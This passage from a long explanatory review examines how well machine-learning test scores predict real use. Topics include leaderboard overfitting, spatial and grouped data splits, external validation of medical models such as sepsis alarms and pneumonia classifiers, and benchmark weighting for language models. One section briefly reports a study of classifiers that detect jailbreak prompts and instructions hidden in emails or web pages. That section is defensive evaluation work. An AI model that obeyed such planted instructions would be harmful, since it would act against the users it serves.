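Recht and colleagues offer two reasons why ordinary research may be safer than the theory suggests. Researchers may already follow something like the Ladder without intending to, because they mostly build on models that beat the previous record. They also submit trained networks, which tend to make the same mistakes, so luck affects the result less when they pick the best network than it would if they picked the best of many random guesses. The replication gave little evidence favoring either explanation over the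 other.

### The hidden half of Kaggle's test sets

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, usually splits the test cases at random into a public part and a private part, the kind of hidden half that ImageNet lacks. Contestants submit predictions for all the cases without knowing which are which. They see only their public score until the competition ends, and the private score decides the winner.

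*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, most of which had different data and many kinds of model. Both parts come from the same random split, so this comparison can also detect inflation that affects all models equally.

Researchers found very little difference between public and private scores. In 29 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within about 2 points, and it was negative about as often as positive. The competition with the most submissions, 35,247, had nearly identical public and private scores.

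The five exceptions had other problems. One did not split its data at random. Three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 cases. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so its effective sample size may have been tiny.

The best submissions showed some signs of overfitting. In one large competition, the public score of the top tenth was about 1 point too high. In most of the competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examined closely, public and private scores also differed by more than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. But with about 200,000 test cases, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The researchers tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against adaptivity.

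*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that contestants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. But some of its examples are the competitions with the largest gaps between public and hidden scores, so these can't show how common such gaps are. A better reason for caution is that Kaggle contestants know a hidden score will decide the prize. Researchers who report results on a public test set usually face no such check, so they may have less reason to avoid chasing small gains.

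Kaggle's results also provide little evidence about very small test sets. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) says that the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition in solving visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged a risk of overfitting. That is 100 scores per task, far too many for the theory to offer any protection.

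### Rankings hold up better than scores

Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss two more recent image collections, LAIONet (2025) and ImageNot (2026), that repeat the pattern Recht and colleagues found. Accuracy on both was far below that on ImageNet, but the order of the models was stable. The ImageNot study also retrained six well-known designs from scratch on the new images, and each brought an improvement similar to the one on ImageNet. This is stronger evidence of progress than retesting old models, because tuning to ImageNet's particular test images couldn't have helped on a different collection.

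*MS MARCO* (2021) compared text search systems on 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. The system that ranked first on the public queries ranked third or fourth on average across resamples of the private queries, scored with the same kind of relevance labels. With only 45 queries, chance alone can move a system by several places.

Models with similar scores can also change rank, even on large test sets. The best ImageNet model led the fourth-best by 0.4 points on the old images, but both scored 72.2% on the new ones. The new set's margin of error was about 0.9 points, too large to confirm the original order. Differences between models also depend on what counts as a correct answer. About a fifth of ImageNet's images have several plausible labels, and Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the gaps between models narrowed when experts allowed more than one label per image.

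They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how often a model will be wrong on other images. Knowing which model is better is often enough for a researcher choosing between two methods, but a hospital deciding how many of a classifier's answers doctors should check needs the error rate.

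## Should data be split by place, group or time instead of at random?

A random split makes the test cases resemble the training cases. If a model will be used on less familiar cases, its developers can hold out whole regions, patients, years or sources instead. Such splits usually give lower scores, and researchers disagree about when the lower score is closer to the model's true performance. The most detailed debate is about ecological maps, where researchers can use simulations to compare a model's predictions with the right answer at every point.

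### Predicting the biomass of a forest

A forest's biomass, the weight of its living trees, determines how much carbon the forest stores. Two widely used maps of tropical biomass show opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although the models behind them had good test scores. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, argue that the tests were flawed.

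They took logging inventories from five countries, covering 11.8 million trees, and averaged the biomass over squares one kilometre wide. After removing unsuitable squares, they had 28,225 left. They trained a random forest to predict each square's biomass from nine satellite measurements of reflected light and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil.

With a random ten-fold split, the model had an R², the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, of 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The team then grouped the squares into 44 regions, each at most 150 km across, and held out one region at a time. R² fell to 0.14, and the root-mean-square error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Predicting the average biomass everywhere would have given an error of 82 tonnes per hectare.

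The two results differ because of spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. Researchers measure it by averaging the squared difference in biomass over all pairs of squares a given distance apart. This average is small for neighbours and grows with distance until the squares in a pair are no more alike than any two squares in the forest. In central Africa, the average stopped growing at about 120 km. After a random split, almost every test square has training squares much closer than that.

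Ploton and colleagues then ran a buffered test on 1,000 squares. For each test square, they removed all training squares within a chosen distance, from 0 to 150 km, retrained the model and predicted the test square's value. R² was 0.50 without a buffer, about 0.15 at 50 km, and close to zero beyond 100 km. They used only test squares whose climate, terrain and reflected light stayed within the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar conditions are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

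A second model, given only each square's latitude and longitude, did about as well at every distance. That model had no information about climate or vegetation, so it could only estimate a square's biomass from its neighbours. The full model could do the same without the coordinates, because its 36 variables reveal a square's approximate location, much as the ribs and pacemaker in an X-ray can identify a patient. When the team trained a model to predict location from these variables, its error was about 25 km.

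Ploton and colleagues also re-examined a published global map of nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil. The original model used 73 variables and had an R² of 0.86 with a random split, while a model that used only coordinates had an R² of 0.8.

### The case for a random sample of the map

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) object in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that these tests measure the wrong quantity. They define a map's accuracy as its average error over all its squares. Comparing the map with biomass measured in squares drawn at random from the whole map gives an unbiased estimate of that average, however strongly neighbouring squares resemble each other.

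Each square of the finished map has a fixed error, and chance only decides which squares enter the average, as in a random split of a fixed pool. If 70% of the map lies within 10 km of a training square, then on average 70% of the test squares will too. Their small errors should count in the result because people will also use those parts of the map. The test squares are drawn independently of each other, even though biomass values are correlated across the map.

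Wadoux and colleagues tested the argument on a 928 km by 1,642 km part of the Amazon basin, using an existing biomass map as the truth. They drew 500 training squares, trained a random forest, and compared several estimates of its error with its real error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three layouts: a regular grid, scattered points and clusters.

A separate random sample of 500 test squares gave an unbiased estimate for all three layouts. A random split gave a nearly unbiased estimate for the grid and the scattered points. Its estimate was too optimistic for the clusters, where every test square had training squares nearby but most of the map did not. Holding out regions gave estimates that were too pessimistic for all three layouts, and the buffered test was much too pessimistic.

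The buffer's size helps explain this. With 500 scattered points in an area this large, a typical square is about 28 km from the nearest point. The buffered test removed all training squares within 350 km, so it measured the model's error in a situation that almost never occurred on the map.

One weakness of the simulation is that it treated as truth a map produced by a model, one of the two maps whose test scores Ploton and colleagues had questioned. Such a map is smoother than a real forest and easier to predict. In *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, de Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this problem in their own similar simulations, but see no reason why it would change the general direction of the biases.

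The two sides also have different uses in mind, so both can be right. Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, points out that Wadoux and colleagues want to measure the accuracy of one map over a defined area, while their opponents worry about models used far from any training data. The forest inventories came from logging concessions in central Africa with large gaps between them, so splitting these data at random does not produce the random sample of the region that Wadoux and colleagues defend.

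The forest figures show how much the gaps matter. The model's error was about 57 tonnes per hectare close to training squares and about 82 beyond 100 km. Suppose a map consists only of these two kinds of square. Because the squared errors are what we average, a map with 90% of its squares close to training data has an error of

√(0.9 × 57² + 0.1 × 82²) ≈ 60

A random split would give an error of 57, which is nearly right. If only half the squares are close, the true error is 71, so the random split's estimate is 14 too low. A test that uses only distant squares would give 82 for both maps.

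De Bruin and colleagues, who include all four people who raised the objection, tested five layouts of 5,000 sample points across western Europe. When the points were spread evenly or at random, a random split estimated the model's error accurately, and holding out regions overestimated it. For moderately clustered points, they recommend a random split that weights each error by the inverse of the local sample density, so that crowded areas don't dominate the average.

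De Bruin and colleagues copied the fifth layout from Ploton and colleagues' data, including the gaps. On this layout, holding out regions came closest to the true error, and most of the other estimates were far too optimistic. So Ploton and colleagues' spatial split was reasonable for their layout. But de Bruin and colleagues warn that nobody can tell in advance how large the held-out regions should be, and a different size would give a different error estimate.

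### Matching the distances

Meyer and Pebesma argue in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* (2022) that a test should match the conditions in which the model is used to make the map. For example, if half the map is more than 50 km from any training point, about half the test points should be too. Random and spatial splits can both achieve this, but only by chance.

*kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose a split by matching distances. The method first measures the distance from each point on the map to the nearest training point. It then tries up to 100 ways of dividing the data, from a few large clusters to many small ones, and measures how far each test point would be from its nearest training point. It keeps the split whose distances best match those on the map. If the data aren't clustered to begin with, it uses a random split.

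In a simulation of the Iberian Peninsula, this method gave reasonably accurate estimates for all five layouts tested. The estimates were more accurate when the distances matched more closely, and the quality of the match explained 66% of the variation in the gap between the estimated and true root-mean-square error. In a second simulation, covering Europe, match quality explained only 28% of that variation, and the method underestimated the error for strongly clustered data. Geographic distance therefore only partly measures how much a place differs from the training data.

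In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) reran the Amazon simulation with a wider range of layouts. They found that matching the distances gave reliable estimates when training points were scattered, unevenly spread or clustered, but not when the model had to predict a region separate from its training data. In that case, every split they tried made the model look better than it was, because no division of the training region's data could reproduce the conditions in the new region.

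Meyer and Pebesma propose greying out the parts of a map where this is likely to happen. The method compares predictor values, such as rainfall and elevation, at each point on the map with those in the training data. If they differ more than the test cases differed from the training cases during cross-validation, the point falls outside the model's "area of applicability". In the Amazon simulation, the estimated error was closer to the true error inside this area.

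The area where the test score applies is much smaller after a random split than after a spatial one, because a random split tests the model only on familiar conditions. A random split's high score may therefore be correct for only a small part of the map. But the method can't detect every problem, since two regions with the same rainfall and elevation may differ in forest biomass because of a factor missing from the model's inputs, such as past logging.

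A random split can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) mapped nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany. Standard cross-validation overestimated the error, apparently because the measuring stations over-represented places where pollution was hard to predict. They corrected this by weighting the test errors so that both the distances and the environmental conditions matched those of the whole country. This weighting only works if the test cases include every kind of situation on the map.

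### Which split does the X-ray classifier need?

A good split puts the test cases as far from the training data as the cases the model will be used on, whether that distance is in kilometres, in time, or between patients or hospitals. The X-ray developers therefore need a different split for each claim they want to make.

| Claim | What to hold out | What training and test still share |
|---|---|---|
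| The classifier can read new images of the same 500 patients | Each patient's latest images | Patients, scanners and hospital |
| It can read images of new patients at this hospital | All images of some patients | Scanners and hospital |
| It can read images from new hospitals | All images from one hospital at a time | Only what the hospitals have in common |

The first claim matters if the hospital wants to monitor patients it already knows. Holding out whole patients would then underestimate the classifier's performance, because the classifier can use what it has learned about each person. For the second claim, a grouped split by patient is the right test, and a random split by image would overestimate performance. To test the third claim, the developers need data from several hospitals, not just 10,000 images from one.

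Models are often used on a mixture of known and new groups. Suppose a classifier misreads 4% of new images of patients in its training data and 10% of images of other patients, and 30% of next year's images will show patients in the training data. Its error next year will be 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.2%. A random split would give an estimate of about 4%, and a split by patient would give 10%.

A temporal split, which trains on earlier images and tests on later ones, can reproduce this mixture without anyone estimating it. Some patients will return in the test period, just as some will return next year, so the developers should keep them in the test set. A random split would let the classifier train on images taken after the ones it is tested on, although Roth found that this doesn't always raise the score.

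The time gap between the training and test images should also match the gap in use. Suppose the developers retrain the classifier each January and use it until December, and a confirmed diagnosis takes three months to arrive. The newest labelled images in January are then from the end of September, so the classifier will read images taken 3 to 15 months after its last training image, and the test images should cover the same range. The developers can repeat the test with earlier cut-off dates to see how much the error varies from year to year.

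### Leaving out whole data sets

Companies that run language models use classifiers to detect malicious prompts. Some ask for harmful information, and others hide instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Developers usually train and test these classifiers on a mixture of public data sets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 such data sets, with about 105,000 prompts, and trained a classifier on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

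The classifier had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same data sets as its training prompts. Fomin then merged two closely related data sets and held out each of the resulting 17 in turn, training on the other 16. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the classifier ranked 8.8% of pairs of malicious and harmless prompts in the wrong order, up from 0.3%. Classifiers built on three other language models had AUCs above 0.99 in ordinary cross-validation and between 0.829 and 0.920 when Fomin held out whole data sets.

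One likely reason is that six of the data sets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so recognising which of these a prompt came from is enough to classify it. A second classifier could identify a prompt's data set 89% of the time from the same activations. But the scores also fell on data sets that contain both kinds of prompt. On jayavibhav, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test prompts and 69.1% when the whole data set was held out. On safeguard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

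Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. In a version of the classifier with more interpretable features, removing 14 features that depended on particular data sets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Part of the fall to 0.912 could also come from the calculation, which pools the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers. If some classifiers give higher scores in general, pooling mixes up the ranking and lowers the AUC, as happened with leave-one-out cross-validation. The results on single data sets avoid this problem, and many are poor. For example, the classifier detected only 42.8% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench when that data set was held out.

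### Why a few sources are not enough

Leaving out one source at a time gives one result per source, so 105,000 prompts from 17 data sets provide only 17 results. Fomin's accuracies average 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points. If the data sets were a random sample of all the sources that the classifier might be used on, the average would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, and accuracy on one more data set could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 100%. The 95% interval that Fomin gives for the AUC is only 0.911 to 0.915, because it was calculated as if the prompts were independent.

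Meyer and Pebesma describe the same problem on maps. If all the training data come from a few clusters, many pairs of points lie far apart, but they provide little independent information about what changes over such distances. With four clusters, for example, thousands of distant pairs of points would all come from the same six pairs of clusters.

The data sets also weren't a random sample, because researchers chose which ones to publish and Fomin chose which of those to include. Fomin notes that if several of them were built the same way, leaving one out will underestimate the gap between the test and real use. If the data sets differ from the prompts that companies receive, the result could be too high or too low. Attackers can also write new prompts to evade the classifier, and none of these tests measure how well it handles them.

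The X-ray developers would face the same difficulty with five hospitals. The hospitals that agree to share images may all be large university hospitals, and then the test measures how well the classifier transfers from some university hospitals to another. If all five use scanners from the same manufacturer, that manufacturer's images will be in both the training and test data whichever hospital the developers leave out.

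## How far do scores fall when models are put to use?

When researchers test a medical model at a new hospital, its AUC usually falls by a few hundredths, though it sometimes falls much further or rises. Part of the change often has little to do with the model, because the new test may define the disease differently or include patients who are easier to diagnose. Models tested on the same new data often keep their ranking even when all their scores fall.

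### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested the networks on patients from both places whose images were not used in training, and on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana, which no network had trained on. The table gives the AUCs.

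| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH network scored 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, and the Mount Sinai network scored 0.085 lower at the NIH than at Mount Sinai. Both also scored lower in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so those drops could be due to chance.

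The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop, from 0.931 on the pooled test set to 0.815 in Indiana. But it scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested within each hospital, so it did at least as well in Indiana. The pooled score is so high because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. If you draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the pooled test set, there is about a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A model that recognises only the hospital ranks all of these pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays are from the same hospital, and the model ranks half of those correctly by chance. Its AUC is therefore about 0.86, which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

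A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A model trained on only one hospital's X-rays can therefore also learn to predict pneumonia by recognising where the image was taken.

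To test whether the networks exploited such differences, Zech and colleagues put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied the share of those cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
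| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The better a network did at the two hospitals it had trained on, the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures have margins of error of about 0.09, so their exact order could be due to chance, but the gains at the training hospitals clearly did not carry over to Indiana.

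The hospitals also differed in their labels and patients. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were outpatients. Zech and colleagues could not separate the effects of labels, patients and scanners.

### Two versions of a sepsis alarm

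Epic Systems, a health records company, sells hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

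The score may have dropped more because Michigan defined and timed sepsis differently than because its patients were different. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the CDC's and Medicare's, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. If Epic had used Michigan's definition, the model might have scored poorly even at the hospitals where Epic developed it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction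 Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside tests of this version.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84.

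This time the score held up. But all four health systems had first adjusted the model using their own past patients, so the test doesn't show how it would do at a hospital that installed it unchanged. The two highest scores came from the systems where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and such cases are probably easier to predict. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the system.

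The alerts may also have influenced the labels. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

### What reviews find, and two models that held up

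*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict whether intensive care patients will deteriorate. Only 84 tested a model on patients from a hospital that had not supplied training data. In these, the AUC fell by 0.037 on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The largest fall was 0.391 and the largest rise was 0.140.

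This average may be too optimistic for other models. Rockenschaub and colleagues point out that researchers who test a model elsewhere may have designed it to transfer. Also, 70 of the 84 studies used one or both of two American databases, and one of these, MIMIC, comes from a single hospital. The review *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025) found larger losses, often of nearly 0.05 to 0.1. Outside tests are still uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found them in 27 of 75 studies of sepsis patients, and only three studies had collected evidence prospectively.

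Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University in North Carolina, scored higher in Ohio than it had at Duke. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran it on records of 205,005 visits to four Ohio emergency departments and found AUCs between 0.906 and 0.960. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the original AUC at Duke as 0.882 in one place and 0.83 in another, both below the Ohio range.

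The higher AUC doesn't necessarily mean the alerts were more useful in Ohio. Most people who visit an emergency department clearly don't have sepsis, and ranking them below the sepsis patients raises the AUC. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many alerts are false, was lower in Ohio (0.177 to 0.252) than at Duke (0.257). Some of the researchers work at the Duke institute that runs the model.

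The strongest evidence that a model can stay accurate in use comes from eye screening in India. Google's system examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and has screened more than 600,000 patients in the state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, drew about 400 images at random each quarter and had three ophthalmologists grade each one. This is close to the test the theory calls for, since the sample came from the patients the system was serving. The system detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. For a broader category of sight-threatening disease, the figures were 95.9% and 94.9%, compared with 91.4% and 95.4% in an earlier trial in Thailand.

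Many of the researchers work for the companies behind the system. Some of its training images came from Indian hospitals, so patients like these were not entirely new to it. The researchers also kept only images on which all three graders agreed, which may have removed some difficult cases. The accuracy figures also leave out photographs too poor to grade, which were 13.1% of the sample by the ophthalmologists' grading and 20.9% by the system's. Patients with such photographs go to a doctor, so the system doesn't miss their disease, but it doesn't reduce the doctor's work.

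Leaving out such patients can make a system look more useful than it is. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) found that two other eye-screening systems couldn't assess 5.7% and 7.8% of patients because of missing images. Suppose a system can't assess 7.8% of patients and finds 95% of cases among the rest. If the disease is equally common in both groups and nobody follows up the unassessed patients, the system finds 0.922 × 95%, or about 88%, of all cases.

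### Accuracy over time

A model can also lose accuracy over time in the place its training data came from. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built the data sets in *Retiring Adult* from US census surveys that cover every state and several years. One task is to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) report in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* that models trained on one year of these data become less accurate with each later year. They found the same pattern when they trained models on 2014 data from the four largest states and tested them on later years.

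Inflation may explain part of this decline. As wages rise, the share of people earning over $50,000 grows, so a model trained on 2014 data will increasingly underestimate it. Raising the threshold in line with average wages would remove this effect, and any remaining decline would come from other changes, such as shifts in which occupations pay well.

A model's score can stay stable while its predictions for individuals change. Höltgen and Williamson trained one set of models on 2017 data and another on data from 2014 to 2017, then tested both on 2018 data. The two sets were about equally accurate, but for around 10% of people, the best-performing models' predictions differed by at least 10% depending on the training years.

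Höltgen and Williamson also cite *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela et al., 2022) as evidence that models degrade over time in other fields too. But scores don't always fall on later data. At Duke, Sepsis Watch had an AUC of 0.882 on held-out patients from its original period and 0.943 on a later group. Roth's comparison of random and time-ordered splits also gave mixed results.

### The straight line

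Some benchmarks directly measure how natural shifts in the data affect scores. WILDS, a collection of data sets from Stanford, includes tasks whose test cases come from different hospitals, places or periods than the training cases. A developer can compare a model's score on these shifted cases with its in-distribution score, which is its score on new cases from the training sources.

Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared accuracy on the original and shifted data for more than 100,000 models across 60 shifts, including some from WILDS. The shifts usually lowered every model's accuracy, but often by an amount that was easy to predict from its original accuracy. On a graph of new accuracy against original accuracy, the models lay close to a straight line, whatever their design, training method or amount of training data. Recht and colleagues found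 the same pattern when they rebuilt ImageNet's test set.

Language data gave the same result. Researchers had been comparing models for more than five years on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Miller rebuilt its test set with the original method and found no sign that researchers had overfitted to the old one. Miller also made three test sets from other kinds of text. Accuracy fell a lot on these, but by similar amounts across models, so the models' ranking often stayed the same.

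Because so many different algorithms fell on the same line, Miller concludes that sensitivity to shifts is probably a property of the benchmark data sets, and that better algorithms alone are unlikely to remove it. But the line was found among existing models, so a future method could still depart from it.

### Where the order changes

Miller found that the line fits less well for some shifts, including certain artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images and WILDS's tissue images from different hospitals. A developer therefore can't assume that a medical model will follow the line just because most photograph classifiers do.

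Even a strong relationship between old and new scores doesn't reliably predict which of two closely scored models will do better on the new test. Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and the models scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1 point. Two models that differ by 5 points on the original test will almost never swap places on the new one, but two that differ by half a point will swap 36% of the time. The correlation between old and new scores can still be above 0.99 if the full set of models ranges from poor to excellent.

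The ranking of models can also change when they have trained on different data. In the pneumonia study, each hospital's test set favoured the network trained on that hospital's patients. The NIH network scored 0.750 on NIH patients, against 0.717 for the Mount Sinai network, but on Mount Sinai patients it scored 0.695 against 0.802. In the experiment with varied pneumonia rates, the ranking in Indiana was the exact reverse of the ranking at the training hospitals, because the networks that scored best at the training hospitals had relied most on recognising the hospital.

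Epic's two sepsis models kept their ranking, with the second version beating the first at all four health systems. But a hospital choosing between a model and its own doctors can't assume that their ranking will hold, because a shift in the data may affect people and models differently, as it did with the graduate students on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set.

### When is a ranking enough?

A researcher comparing two methods needs only to know which one is better, and so does a hospital that has already decided to buy one of two classifiers. A clear lead on the original test is useful evidence of this, provided that neither model gains more than the other from a shortcut that won't work elsewhere.

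A ranking of patients can also be enough. If an intensive care unit has one free bed, doctors need to know which patient is at greatest risk more than they need to know the exact risk. The AUC measures this kind of ranking, so it can stay high even when the predicted risks are wrong. For example, the Mount Sinai pneumonia network's AUC fell by only 0.085 at the NIH, but NIH patients whose predicted risk was 10 percentage points higher had an actual pneumonia rate only about half a point higher.

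A hospital that wants to use alerts must choose the score at which the alarm sounds, so it needs to know more than how its patients rank. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's second model, the University of Michigan had to set the alarm at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed more cases. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe an extreme example from a 2019 sepsis competition. The AUC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but on a measure that rewarded timely warnings, using the predictions was worse than making none.

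Staffing also depends on what share of alarms are false. With alarms set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% of the patients that Epic's model flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. Staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one case at Michigan, and about four at Oregon.

This workload can change even if a model is equally good at recognising sick and healthy patients everywhere. Write s for the share of sick patients that a model flags, h for the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears, and p for the share of all patients who are sick. Then

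share of flagged patients who are sick = sp / [sp + (1 − h)(1 − p)]

For severe cases in the Indian eye-screening programme, s is 0.970, h is 0.964 and p is 0.037, so about 51% of the patients the system flags as severe have severe disease. At a clinic where only 1% of patients had severe disease, that share would fall to 21%. The clinic can calculate this in advance if it knows its own p and has reason to believe that s and h will stay the same. Otherwise, it has to measure them on its own patients.

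## What does a language model's test score sample from?

An eye clinic can randomly sample its own patients, but the developer of a general-purpose language model has no such population to sample, because people use the same model to draft contracts, fix software and check homework. Developers instead use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Somebody wrote or picked each question, many questions come in related groups, and the questions may have appeared in the model's training data.

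### Benchmark questions and real use

The mix of subjects in a benchmark depends on what its makers could find or write. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, has 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry. A plain average therefore gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry. Suppose one model gets 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right, and another gets 80% and 90%. The first model wins by 84% to 81% if every question counts equally, but the second wins by 85% to 70% if each subject counts equally. Which weighting is right depends on what people will use the model for.

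In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) with the American labour market. They used a language model to match the benchmark tasks to occupations. Most of the tasks fell under computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of American workers. Only 1.4% of the tasks concerned management and 0.3% law, although people do most of the work in both fields on computers. Wang and colleagues think benchmark makers prefer programming because programming tasks are easy to specify and grade.

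The target could also be how people use language models now, rather than the labour market. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, publishes statistics on how people use it. According to The Decoder, coding was the most common use in February 2026, at 35%. The emphasis on programming looks much less lopsided when compared with present use. Present use is an imperfect target too, since people may avoid asking for things that models do badly.

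The usage records also show that the target is spread across many tasks. Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 work tasks in Claude conversations, and the ten most common made up only 24% of the total in November. By February their share had fallen to 19%, as Anthropic reported in March. A benchmark that matched the November mix would have been slightly out of date by then.

Other comparisons find gaps in the kinds of help that benchmarks cover. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) examined six common uses and found that two, reviewing someone's work and putting data into a structured form, had no benchmarks. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with questions people had asked language models. The benchmarks concentrated on science and looking up facts, while users more often wanted practical knowledge and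 structured explanations.

### Questions that come in groups

Reading tests often have several questions about one passage, so their results depend on each other much like X-rays of one patient. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed that developers account for this with clustered standard errors. (This is not the Miller who rebuilt the SQuAD test set.) With sᵢ for the score on question i and s̄ for the average score,

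clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. The square root of the result is the clustered standard error. If a model tends to get all the questions about a passage right or all of them wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. Unlike the design effect formula, this calculation needs no separate estimate of the correlation, and it works for groups of different sizes.

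Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The standard errors are in points, and the last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
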